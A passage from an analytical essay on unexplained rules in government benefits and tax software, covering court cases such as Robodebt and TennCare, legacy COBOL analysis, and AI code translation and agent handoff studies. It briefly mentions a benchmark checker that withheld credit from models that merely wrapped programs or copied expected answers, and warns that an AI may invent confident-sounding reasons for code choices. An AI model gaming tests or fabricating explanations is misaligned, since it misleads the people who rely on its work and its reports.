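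Of all the cases, this one is closest to a small forgotten choice like the 4.3. Somebody put the question into the program, and the state produced no record of who did it or why. But a newspaper reported it within weeks of the launch, when the people who built the system were probably still easy to find. Citron's article doesn't mention anyone asking them, so the question's origin is undocumented but may not have been forgotten.

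The question may not have affected anyone's benefits either. Citron imagines a woman whom the system refuses to treat as homeless and who can't find out whether the "beggar" answer was the reason, but the article gives no real case in which the answer changed a decision.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how much home care disabled people needed. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the person had "no foot problems". Its designers presumably counted foot problems as a reason for more care and did not consider patients without a foot. Some severely disabled people were left alone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

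The law did not specify how many hours each patient should get, so a judge could not check the program's answer against a statute, as a judge could in Colorado. The lawsuits were mainly about how the agency had adopted the new method and explained the cuts to patients. The state case was about whether the agency had properly notified the public before making the change.

When the patients' lawyers questioned officials in federal court, they admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked. Its authors and the software vendors could not or would not explain it. The agency and its partners also admitted that they had missed errors the patients' side found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. Courts eventually barred the agency from using the system.

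*The Automated Administrative State* reports that nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients were affected. This is probably too high, since most people on Medicaid don't receive home care. The figure may refer only to the home-care program.

The algorithm fits the definition of a forgotten choice, because somebody chose its rules and nobody at the agency could explain them. "Forgotten" is slightly inaccurate, though, because the agency's staff apparently never knew the reasons for the rules. Naur described programs that die when the team that understands them breaks up, but the people who understood the Arkansas program had never worked for the agency. The testimony is strong evidence of what officials knew, but weaker evidence about the authors and vendors, who may have had reasons not to explain their product.

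### TennCare's missing categories

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.7 million people. They use a website and call center named TennCare Connect, but separate software, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, decides who qualifies. Deloitte designed and built that software, and the state launched it in 2019. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) names Kimberly Hagan as the official who had the final say over its design. Hagan was still approving changes to it when the case went to trial in 2023.

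Before TennCare ends anyone's coverage, it must consider every category in which the person might qualify. Each category has its own income rules. One is for people who became disabled before the age of 22 and lost a federal cash benefit because Social Security began paying them on a parent's record. TennCare must ignore those Social Security payments when it calculates their income. Michael Hill belonged in this category, but the new system put him in another one that ignores less income. It then calculated that his income was too high and began the process of ending his coverage. The state did not properly load the markers for Hill's category until April 2023.

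Another error came partly from the state's previous computer system. DiJuana Davis's family and an unrelated family had the same case number in that system, and the state merged their records when it moved them to the new one. TennCare then sent Davis's mail to the wrong address. When she didn't answer letters she never received, the system ended coverage for her and her five children, and she missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

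Enrollees sued in 2020. The state argued that its system was designed to check every category, and that any wrong results came from inaccurate data, mistakes by workers or other defects. Judge Waverly Crenshaw rejected this defense in August 2024, holding that the errors of the software and the workers were TennCare's own. He also found that officials had known about the faults and been slow to fix them.

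The ruling doesn't establish how many people lost coverage because of the software. The lawsuit covers nearly everyone who has lost TennCare coverage since March 2019, some of whom will have lost it correctly. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals and resolved about 84 percent of them in the person's favor without a hearing. Many of these people may only have had to send in a missing document. But when TennCare resolves an appeal this way, nobody has to establish which rule went wrong, so a faulty rule could stay in the software through thousands of successful appeals.

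The court found violations of the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It sent the parties to mediation instead of immediately ordering a remedy. In September 2024, the court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says the court will hold a hearing on the remedy if mediation fails.

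Some of the defects remained because officials had decided to fix other things first. Until December 2022, the letters that ended people's coverage cited a 95-page chapter of regulations instead of the specific rule. Hagan testified that TennCare had recognized in August 2019 that it had a duty to be more specific, but had worked on changes it considered more urgent.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare payments that the government believed people had received by underreporting their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could question ministers and officials under oath, published its report in July 2023.

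The rule in the software, like the 4.3, converted income from one period to another. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a year or some other long period. If a person didn't supply better evidence, the scheme spread that income evenly over the period.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income:

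```
actual income:    13 fortnights at A$2,000, then 13 at A$0
averaged income:  26 fortnights at A$1,000
```

The average makes it look as if this person hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand repayment of money the person had been entitled to.

The origin of this rule was already known. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The Commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. In 2017, members of an administrative tribunal began ruling that averages could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed these decisions nor stopped the scheme. In 2018, a law firm gave advice similar to that of the department's lawyers, and officials left it in draft.

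The government conceded the point in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021, the judge who approved the settlement of a class action put the unlawful demands at about A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$750 million of this. It canceled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

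Robodebt is a counterexample to the idea that bad rules survive in software because their authors have left. Officials knew what the rule was, defended it in public and had the power to stop using it. Software let them apply it to far more people than staff could have handled.

The scheme's defenders also described averaging as a long-standing practice. The government had used it before 2015, but the Commission found that this earlier use was much more limited. Calling a rule old can make a recent decision look like one that nobody now in office made.

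### Which of these rules were forgotten?

A single system can contain rules with different histories, so it makes more sense to sort the rules than the systems.

| Rule or defect | Most likely origin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's income limits for cancer patients | Programmer's error | The limits contradicted federal and state law |
| Colorado's "beggar" question | Unreviewed interpretation | No policy called for it, and Citron found no record of who added it |
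| Arkansas's formula for hours of care | Forgotten choice, though the agency may never have known the reasons | Officials testified that they did not know how it worked |
| Tennessee's missing category markers | Programmer's error | The state intended the system to check every category |
| Tennessee's 95-page citation | Deliberate policy | Hagan testified that other changes came first |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Deliberate policy | Officials continued it despite legal warnings |

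None of these cases proves that an agency once knew the reasons for a rule and lost them as its staff left. The Arkansas formula is the best-documented example of a rule that an organization could not explain, because officials admitted this in court. The "beggar" question might be a second example, but only if the people who built the system could not explain it either.

Errors can also be hard to distinguish from interpretations. A programmer who added an income limit for cancer patients may have copied the wrong line or believed that the general limits applied to everyone. The code would look the same either way, so without notes from the time, a reader can't tell which happened.

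Some rules have no line of code to trace because they result from an option the software lacks. In 2005, Floridians could apply for certain benefits only through an online form, and its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law allowed such applications, but caseworkers could not override the form. The state later settled a legal challenge and agreed to add the option. A designer may have left it out on purpose or never thought of it, and it is even harder to infer the reason from a missing menu item than from a number like 4.3.

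### Citron's case for public review

Citron's main argument is that programmers make public policy without the procedures that normally apply to it. An American agency usually has to give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and to publish a draft and consider public comments when it makes a rule for many people. Benefits software that distorts a rule both creates a new rule, which the public has never seen, and decides the applicant's case under it. A hearing is of limited use if nobody can tell which rule the software applied.

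Citron argues that a programming mistake can count as a policy because courts look at what an agency does as well as what it intends. In one case, a federal appeals court found that an agency had in effect adopted a rule by following a supposedly nonbinding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A program that applies the same distorted rule to every applicant is even more consistent than that agency was.

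This argument is more convincing for the "beggar" question than for the limits on cancer patients. The public could usefully have debated whether to ask homeless people that question. The law already ruled out the limits, and Citron accepts that an agency can correct such a mistake without public debate. Citron also accepts that programmers inevitably interpret the law, as the experiments on encoding it suggest, and that an agency can't hold a consultation on every interpretation, so somebody has to notice which ones are important.

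Citron also argues that courts undervalue the work of examining code. American courts decide how thorough a hearing must be by weighing the cost of extra procedures against their likely benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to explain a program in a dispute over $3,000 of benefits. A court that considers only this dispute will probably refuse to involve the expert. But if the expert finds a wrong rule that would have affected 2,000 other people, the cost is about $20 a person, and the agency doesn't have to pay for the same discovery again. The court, however, has to decide before anyone knows whether the expert will find anything.

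### Would her safeguards catch the 4.3?

Citron proposes that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. In Colorado, the trail would have helped people distinguish a wrong rule from a typing error. In the invented benefit program, it would show an applicant that the agency had multiplied $600 by 4.3, but not why the agency did so.

Agencies should also test their software against cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and whenever the rules change. The experts would have to decide the right answers in advance. To decide whether someone who earns $600 a week qualifies, they would need to choose a multiplier, and if they chose 52/12, they would discover that the program used a different one. This may be the best of the proposals for exposing a hidden choice, provided someone thinks to include a case so close to the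 limit.

Citron proposes requiring vendors to publish their code, which would let outsiders look for wrong rules. But a systems analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would be slow and expensive even if the state released it. Citron also suggests review boards that would let benefit recipients and others comment on a system's design, and advises agencies to consider not automating policies that have never been through public rulemaking.

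Other proposals deal with people's tendency to trust computers. Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed the system's recommendations before making them final, but still approved many wrong ones. Citron wants agencies to teach hearing officers that software makes mistakes, and to require them to explain in detail why they relied on its results.

These measures would mostly help people find rules that conflict with the law. They would do less to preserve the reasons for a lawful rule, unless the agency also recorded why it chose each expected answer in its tests. Tests alone would not have prevented Robodebt, because the software did what officials wanted. Public consultation might have prevented it, because the legal problem would have been harder to hide.

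### Human caseworkers also depart from the law

Citron considers the objection that returning decisions to people would only replace programmers' distortions with caseworkers' prejudices. Citron grants that errors in code are more likely to help some people and hurt others at random, whereas a prejudiced official would consistently harm the same group. In response, Citron proposes that software list the factors a caseworker should consider and require the caseworker to enter reasons.

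Evidence from Tennessee supports the objection. NCLEJ's *Federal court* cites a 2019 newspaper investigation that found at least 220,000 children had lost TennCare coverage or were at risk of losing it under a process that depended heavily on mailed paper forms. People also made mistakes when using the new system. In 2023, an employee looked for Patrick Guyton's disability marker in the "normal place", didn't find it, and wrongly concluded that he was in a different category. His mother had explained in writing why he qualified, but TennCare did not consider this.

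In Colorado, by contrast, food stamp errors more than doubled after the state introduced the new system. But caseworkers there already used computers before 2004, so the figures compare a troubled new system with an established one rather than software with people.

A caseworker who misunderstands the law may treat two similar applicants differently. Each may assume that the decision was due to their own circumstances, and nobody may ever collect enough cases to see the pattern. A wrong rule in a program can affect everybody it covers from the first day, but once somebody finds it, the agency can correct it for all future applicants and may be able to identify the past applicants it affected. The Colorado release notes list the software's mistakes, and a similar list for several thousand caseworkers would be very hard to compile. Software therefore makes errors more uniform and, at least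 in principle, easier to prove, although applicants may find them harder to notice without an audit trail.

### The rules that never reach a court

These cases are a poor guide to how many embedded rules are forgotten. People sue when they lose something valuable, so harmful rules are far more likely to reach a court than harmless or generous ones. Nobody who got food stamps because of Colorado's mistake about students had a reason to complain. Citron suspects that if the system had failed less badly, its invalid rules might have stayed hidden.

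Errors that overpay people can still be discovered if someone else pays for them. The federal government, which funds food stamps, pursued Colorado for overpayments. But it is less likely to notice an error that occasionally adds a few dollars.

New systems are also more likely to cause lawsuits than old ones. The Colorado, Arkansas, Tennessee and Australian disputes all began within about four years of a new system or scheme. When an agency changes its software, some recipients lose benefits and can compare the new result with the old. Today's applicants can't make that comparison for a rule that has been in a program since 1985. The lack of very old rules in these cases is therefore only weak evidence that old programs contain few forgotten choices.

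Courts also usually ask whether a rule is lawful and whether the agency followed the right procedure, not whether anyone remembers the reasons for it. Federal rules let states choose their multiplier, so an applicant whom Texas refused because of its 4.33 multiplier would probably have no case, and a judge would have no reason to ask Texas officials where the number came from.

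## Attempts to recover rules and reasons from old code

An agency's staff, or an AI model, can work backward from the code to find out which rules the software applies, without waiting for a lawsuit. Reading the code is often enough to find a number like the 4.3 in the benefit program, but finding out why it is there usually takes evidence from outside the code.

### Tracing a decision back through the code

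Staff can start with one output, such as whether the program approves an applicant. They then look for every line that can affect that output and ignore the rest. Programmers call this *program slicing*, a method that the computer scientist Mark Weiser described around 1980. Here is a slightly longer version of the invented benefit program:

```
1  read name, language, pay, pay_period
2  letters_sent = letters_sent + 1
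3  factor = 4.3
4  if pay_period == "monthly": factor = 1
5  monthly_income = pay * factor
6  if monthly_income <= 2590: decision = "approve"
7  else: decision = "refuse"
8  print_letter(name, language, decision)
```

Lines 6 and 7 set the decision from the monthly income. Line 5 calculates that income from the pay and the factor, lines 3 and 4 set the factor, and line 1 reads the pay and the pay period. Lines 2 and 8 can't change the decision, so the slice consists of lines 1 and 3 to 7.

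Staff can now state the rule in words. The program approves people whose calculated monthly income is at most $2,590. For people paid monthly, it uses their pay unchanged, and for everyone else it multiplies their pay by 4.3. It therefore calculates a monthly income of $5,160 for somebody who earns $1,200 every two weeks. Perhaps people paid every two weeks could not apply when the programmer wrote line 4, or perhaps the programmer forgot about them.

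To check the rule, staff run the program on chosen inputs and save the results as tests. These *characterization tests* record what the program does now, whether or not it is right. Inputs close to the cutoff are more useful, such as weekly pay of $602.32, which the program approves, and $602.33, which it refuses. Tests at $500 and $700 would pass under almost any version of the rule, because $500 leads to approval and $700 to refusal whether the multiplier is 4.0, 4.3 or 52/12.

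By this point staff know the multiplier and whom it affects, but not whether it came from a law, a manager, a programmer who needed some number, or an old machine. The code occasionally contains a clue. COBOL programs declare how many digits each variable can hold, so if a programmer wrote 4.333 into a variable with one decimal place, the slice would contain both the intended number and the reason it was shortened. But if somebody later tidied the code by typing 4.3 instead, the original number would no longer be there.

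Real programs are also harder to slice. In early COBOL, for example, any part of a program can change any variable, so a slice may contain most of the program. If the program reads its multiplier from a file, the value is set outside the code, where slicing can't trace it.

### The French income tax program

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes a much larger reconstruction. France's tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates each household's income tax from an online form. Its staff write the rules in M, a language the authority designed in 1990 and uses only for this. The 2018 rules filled 92,000 lines in 48 files.

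In the 1990s the authority wanted to run the calculation twice with slightly different inputs, to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. M couldn't do this, and nobody at the authority had the expertise to extend the language, so in 1995 staff wrote the extra steps in C, a general-purpose language. The C code grew to 35,000 lines as they added special cases. The authority eventually published most of the M rules after freedom-of-information requests. It kept the C code secret, fearing that attackers could exploit flaws in it, so outsiders still couldn't reproduce a tax bill.

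The researchers also had to work out what M's instructions meant, which took more than a year. M treats a blank entry on the form differently from a zero. Adding 5 to a blank gives 5, but multiplying 5 by a blank gives a blank. The researchers began by typing made-up cases into the authority's online tax simulator and adjusting their definition of M until the answers agreed. This work convinced the authority to take them seriously, and the authority let them read its compiler's source code at its offices, as long as they took no information away.

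The old compiler's output partly explained the odd treatment of blanks. For each rule, the compiler produced two calculations with the same formula. One worked out the amount, and the other used 1 for "filled in" and 0 for "blank" to work out whether there was an amount. Multiplying by a blank therefore meant multiplying by 0 in the second calculation, which made the result blank too. This looks like a side effect of the compiler's design rather than a decision about tax.

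Merigoux and colleagues had less success explaining how the French program rounds. A program normally rounds a positive number to the nearest whole one by adding 0.5 and dropping the decimals. The French program adds 0.50005, so 10.49996 becomes 11 instead of 10. They give the constant but no reason for it. The extra 0.00005 may be there because computers store many decimals inexactly, so an amount that should be 10.5 can come out slightly lower and be rounded down. I find this plausible, but it doesn't explain why the extra amount isn't much smaller, and somebody at the authority may know a better answer.

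The project produced Mlang, an open-source compiler that reads both the M rules and a short program that replaces the C part. The researchers tested it on 476 usable cases from the tests that the authority's lawyers write by hand every year, and it passed all of them. It also passed 1,267 cases made by randomly altering the originals, though these exercised very little that was new. The researchers then generated about 30,000 cases with a fuzzer, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program behave in new ways, and cut them down to 275. These covered more of the rules and exposed a few bugs in Mlang. The authority had not shared its tests for tax that it adjusts after an audit, so that part was harder to check.

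With a working copy, the researchers could ask how much of the program matters for a given question. The whole calculation came to 656,020 basic instructions before Mlang removed the redundant ones:

| Inputs allowed | Results kept | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,459 | All 10,411 | 129,683 |
| All 2,459 | 11 | 99,922 |
| 228, for the authority's simplified simulator | 11 | 4,172 |
| 3, for marital status and two salaries | 1, the income tax | 553 |

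Keeping only 11 of the program's 10,411 results still leaves 77 percent of the instructions. Tracing back from a tax bill doesn't narrow the program down much, because most of its instructions can affect the bill. The program becomes small enough to read only if the reader also limits the kind of household, which means missing any strange rule about other households.

Mlang's perfect score means it agrees with the old program on those cases. If the old program misapplied the tax code in a situation the lawyers never tested, Mlang would misapply it too. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) mentions that the old system may contain mistakes, and argues that the new one will let people understand and debate French tax law in new ways. That argument seems right about what the rules do. People who want to know why a tax credit exists can read the law and look up the debate over it, but there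 may be no such text explaining a rounding constant or a 4.3.

### Translating old programs with AI

AI models can now do much of the translation that used to take specialists years, even though little COBOL was available to train them. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarizing COBOL, reports that the language makes up 0.0186 percent of the programming text in The Stack v3, a large public collection of code, because organizations keep most of their COBOL confidential.

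In April 2026, *legacy bench*, a test by Factory, which sells coding agents, found that moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ "rarely works". OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* reported new results in October. In its COBOL test, a model must rewrite a program in another language without changing what it does. A translation succeeds only if it passes every hidden test and its output matches the original's byte for byte.

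Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6 percent of these translations with little reasoning and 97.9 percent with more. Writing new software in COBOL is harder. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 72.1 percent when building a database engine from scratch in COBOL, compared with 10.9 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Code Migration* (2026), an outside test by Vals AI, gives a lower figure for translation. Models worked offline on 30 programs in modern languages and 10 in COBOL. A separate checker gave no credit to any model that merely wrapped the original program or copied its expected answers. Vals AI publishes an overall score and a score for the modern languages. The difference between them implies that the top five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, each passed about 68 to 70 percent of the hidden tests when translating COBOL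 to Java.

OpenAI's score is much higher even though its standard is stricter, since a translation fails if it fails a single test, so the programs or the tests must differ a good deal. The COBOL programs in the Vals AI test, some of which are synthetic, involve batch jobs, terminal screens and records that persist between runs, all common in government systems. Vals AI has since replaced this version of its test with one that has revised test suites, so faulty tests may have caused some of the failures. I wouldn't use either score as the chance that a particular agency's system would still work after translation.

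Both scores measure whether a translation preserves behavior. A model can do well on them without stating any rule in words. It can also pass with a wrong rule if the tests omit the cases where that rule changes the output. If the benefit program prints only its decisions, the output of a translation that uses 52/12 will match the original's byte for byte unless some test includes weekly pay between about $597.69 and $602.33.

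### Describing the rules

Other researchers use AI to describe what old code does, so that people can review the description before anyone rewrites the code. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes an AI agent that lists both explicit rules, such as a condition in an if-statement, and implicit ones, which it infers from default values, error handling or links between programs. In the benefit program, the 4.3 is explicit, while the treatment of fortnightly pay as weekly pay is implicit. The agent records each rule's location and a confidence score. A high score for the 4.3 would be evidence that the program uses that number, but not that anyone intended it to.

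Such descriptions are hard to check when nobody has a correct one to compare them with. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model may write a fluent summary that completely misinterprets the logic, and concludes that no single measure can catch this. Reviewers who don't know the program will find such a mistake particularly hard to spot.

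Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026), in *LegacyCodeBench*, avoid this problem by extracting claims about behavior from the model's description and running the original program to test each one. If a description of the benefit program included the claim that weekly pay of $610 leads to approval, one run would refute it. They prefer running the program to having another model judge the description, since its judgment may change from day to day, and to having a model rebuild the code from the description, which they consider circular.

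Five AI systems scored between 86 and 92 percent on the 200 COBOL programs in *LegacyCodeBench*. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did nearly as well as products made for COBOL, and none of the five did much worse on the hardest programs. These models are now old, so current ones would probably score higher. But the score also includes completeness and documentation, so 92 percent doesn't mean that 92 percent of the rules were right. An error in one rule out of ten would be serious in a benefits system with thousands of rules.

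Companies may care more about speed. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports that using AI on 3.4 million lines of one organization's code made analysis 3.2 to 3.3 times faster and produced more consistent documents that were easier to trace back to the code. That could make it practical to describe a whole system, though faster analysis isn't necessarily more accurate.

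### Finding out why a rule exists

None of these tests measures whether a model can recover the reason for a rule. Running the program can confirm that it multiplies by 4.3, but not that a director chose the number to help low-paid workers.

Researchers could test whether models can recover reasons by using old programs whose owners kept dated memos explaining particular choices. They could hide the memos, ask models and experienced programmers for the reasons, and compare the answers. The test should include some rules that a programmer picked arbitrarily. Those rules have no policy reason, so a model that always supplies one would get them wrong.

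Until then, an agency has to look for reasons in sources such as old regulations, meeting minutes, manuals, and the memories of former staff. Dates can rule out some explanations. If the line with the 4.3 dates from 1985 and the memo about low-paid workers from 1991, the memo may explain why managers kept the number but not why anyone first chose it. AI could help a great deal by searching scanned records that no employee has time to read.

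Claims that a system has learned an agency's rules need similar care. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. The system may well have worked that fast, but it could have done so with the wrong rules. The claim also doesn't make clear whether the system read the state's policies or imitated past decisions.

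A system that imitated past decisions would have learned the old program's mistakes along with the law, and it could have missed rules that rarely change the outcome. Suppose the benefit agency has 10,000 past decisions on people with weekly pay, and only 40 of them earned between $597.69 and $602.33. A system that used 52/12 would still agree with 99.6 percent of the decisions, and its owners might reasonably think it had learned every rule.

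The state could check the claim by asking the system for its rules, having policy experts compare them with the law, and testing the system on cases close to every limit. Ho and colleagues treat the claim as unproven. They argue that such systems badly lack rigorous evaluation, and that using AI without it probably violates claimants' right to due process. They cite Michigan's automated fraud detection, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93 percent of the time.

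### When nobody can explain a rule

Suppose the agency has searched and found nothing. It can leave the 4.3 alone, or it can change it and see what happens.

The English writer G. K. Chesterton made the best-known argument for leaving such things alone in his 1929 book *The Thing*. He imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would not let him remove it until he could explain why it was there, and might let him then. Somebody must have had a reason to build the fence, and the reformer can't judge whether that reason still applies until he knows what it was.

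This argument has some merit in software, since a strange exception may have been added to fix an old problem. It also requires the person who wants the change to find out why the exception is there, a step they might otherwise skip.

But Chesterton assumed that a rule had a reason worth learning and that a diligent person could learn it. Code can contain rules that nobody chose, such as those created by a typing mistake or by the way an old machine handled a third decimal place. And if the only person who knew the reason has died, a reformer who must learn it before removing the rule can never remove it, however much harm it does. An agency can sometimes justify removing a rule without knowing its history. Colorado's income limits for cancer patients contradicted the law, which was reason enough to remove them.

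Alternatively, an agency can remove the rule while watching closely. It first runs a second copy of the program with 52/12 instead of 4.3 and lists everyone whose results differ. This puts no one at risk because the agency keeps acting on the old results. The list may contain eleven people, or consist almost entirely of one employer's night shift, which might help someone remember why the rule was written. If nothing looks wrong, the agency can switch over for a small group, keep the old version ready, and then extend the change.

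Staff who remove an unexplained rule and watch for problems can miss rare ones. If the rule prevents a serious error in one case out of 10,000, they have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no error in 5,000 cases. They may also miss common problems if the people affected don't know they have lost anything. An online shop that tests a rule this way loses a few orders, but a benefits agency may leave somebody without food for a month.

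I would follow Chesterton for a limited time. The agency should set a deadline for finding the reason and run the two versions side by side until then. Somebody with authority should then decide what the rule ought to be on present grounds and record the decision, including that the original reason is unknown. The deadline should be longer where a wrong removal would be hard to notice or undo, but an unlawful rule shouldn't get this grace period.

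### How a faithful translation renews a forgotten choice

Most organizations that replace old software will not do this for each rule. *CoSTAR* describes direct translation into a modern language as a tempting shortcut because it skips the work of understanding the old program. A team that translates directly aims to keep the program's behavior unchanged, which is what tests like OpenAI's reward.

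Such a translation would make the 4.3 look newer than it is. In the old file it was a bare number in a language few people read, among other signs of age. In the new one it might be a named constant, `WEEKS_PER_MONTH = 4.3`, dated 2026, with a test that fails if anybody changes it. The name is an interpretation that the translator added. The version history may begin on the day of the translation and list an AI model as the author. A programmer in 2040 would have more reason than anyone today to think that somebody had considered the number and approved it.

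The French project's Mlang reproduces the old tax system's rounding constant of 0.50005, because its results would otherwise differ from that system's. Merigoux and colleagues have at least published the constant, in a formal definition of the old system's language as well as in the code, so anyone can now ask about it. In 2020 the tax authority formally approved starting to replace the old system with Mlang.

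Cheaper translation may make the problem worse. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million replacing its COBOL systems, according to *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025). A project that slow gives programmers many chances to ask what a rule is for. In the Vals AI test, GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts cost an average of $6.51 each. The test programs are tiny compared with the bank's systems, but a team that can translate a system in a weekend has little need to talk to the people who use it. The plan to rewrite Social Security's COBOL within months would have left little time for such conversations. Starting afresh, as Naur preferred, would at least make a new team work through the problem that the software was written to solve.

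There is still a good case for translating the code before changing its rules. If a team changes the language and the rules at the same time, it can't tell a deliberate difference from a mistake, and applicants suffer from the confusion. Preserving every result, including the odd ones, lets the team find its errors. It can then change the rules one at a time, in code that more people can read. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that experienced COBOL developers see AI models as aids to their work, not replacements for it. Their knowledge would be most useful in the review after translation, but they may have retired by then.

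The review may never happen, because the new system works and the budget has run out. A translator can make the review more likely by marking values that have no known reason. It could write next to the constant that the number came from the old program, that nobody has found a reason for it, and that it affects people who earn between $597.69 and $602.33 a week.

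## Studies of the code and instructions that AI agents leave to one another

When AI agents build software, the next programmer is often another agent. Unless its operator has set up some form of memory, an agent starts each session knowing nothing about earlier ones, so it can learn about previous work only from the code, the instruction files and any notes it finds. If nobody wrote a note explaining a number in the code, the next agent may not know why it was chosen.

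### What programmers say they are losing

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, from October 2026, gathers accounts from people who build software with AI. Storey and the other researchers searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit for writing about lost understanding. They found 135 pieces and kept 76 after checking their relevance and scoring their quality. Individual practitioners wrote 58 of the 76, and companies or vendors published 11.

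One practitioner writes that a senior engineer who leaves still has memories and leaves notes and messages behind, but that when an AI session ends, "the knowledge that lived in that session's context is simply gone". Robillard's interviews showed that human memory is less dependable than this suggests. Another practitioner warns against asking an AI for the missing reason for a decision, because it may "invent a confident-sounding reason". A third thinks the loss of such reasons is a human problem that AI only amplifies.

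These accounts can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "lack of understanding", so programmers who understood their AI-written code were unlikely to appear. The review also doesn't count the sources that made each point. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after a post by Storey made the term "cognitive debt" better known, so some of the agreement may be imitation, although the researchers excluded pieces that only restated Storey's view. A controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited in the review, is firmer evidence for part of the claim. Participants who let AI steer their work could finish programming tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done.

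### Two agents and an incomplete specification

If agents can't ask each other questions, any decision they need to share has to be in the text they both receive. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested what happens as that text becomes less detailed. Each of its 51 small programming tasks was to write a Python *class*, which combines data with the functions that use it. In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a program combined the halves.

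The functions in a class have to agree on how they store their shared data. A class for a job board might keep its postings in a list, or in a dictionary, which is a table that looks up each posting by a key. Either works, but a function that expects a dictionary will fail when it gets a list. Chacón Sartori made such clashes likely by telling one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The results are the average share of tests that the finished class passed:

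| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structure | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Thinner descriptions lowered the scores of the single agent and the pair by about the same amount, and the pair scored roughly 30 points lower throughout. Part of that gap arose because only the single agent could see the code that sets up the shared data. When Chacón Sartori showed that code to all the agents, the average gap was still 15.7 points. He takes this as evidence that working independently lowers scores in itself. But the two agents still had opposing instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a pair without them would have done than the single agent.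 The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also much less capable than current ones.

In a further test, more relevant to inherited code, a third agent had to combine two conflicting halves written from names and inputs alone. Its classes passed 52.7 percent of the tests when it had the same bare specification and 88.9 percent when it had the full descriptions. The second score was about the same as when one agent wrote everything from those descriptions. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference with the bare specification and slightly lowered the score with the full descriptions. So a newcomer with a good enough text repaired code it had not helped write, which Naur's Group B could not do with its compiler. However, Group B's program was far larger, and these descriptions specified explicitly how to store the data.

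Running the tests usually exposes a clash between a list and a dictionary. Two agents that receive only the words "monthly income" could calculate it differently without any such warning. If one multiplies weekly pay by 4.3 in the eligibility check and the other multiplies it by 52/12 in the letters, both parts run. An applicant who earns $600 a week then gets an approval based on a monthly income of $2,580 and a letter that gives it as $2,600. Chacón Sartori's conflict detector would probably miss this because it compares the form of the code.

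### Contradictory instructions

The text that agents share can also conflict with itself. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts, or the instruction files an agent reads before any user's request, of three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's prompt had 1,490 lines, and the others had fewer than 300.

Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 cases where blocks interfered with each other. Four were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool. One part of the prompt required the agent always to use the tool, while the instructions for saving finished code prohibited it. In another 13, the same rule appeared in two or three places in slightly different words. The copies agreed at the time, but someone could later edit one and overlook the others, as can happen with duplicated code.

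An agent that reads contradictory instructions follows one of them, perhaps not the same one each time, instead of stopping with an error message. Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions over five days and found that only details such as the date and the working folder varied between sessions with the same version of the prompt. Those sessions therefore all begin with the same contradictions.

Mason also asked a series of language models to read the three prompts and note anything interesting. They made 152 remarks. In October 2026 Mason corrected the paper's account of this step. Nobody had recorded whether each remark was right, and the models were told not to repeat earlier findings, so they couldn't confirm one another's. The 21 problems are based on Mason's own labels, which no second person checked. They also come from reading the prompt, which doesn't show how often a contradiction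 leads an agent to do something wrong.

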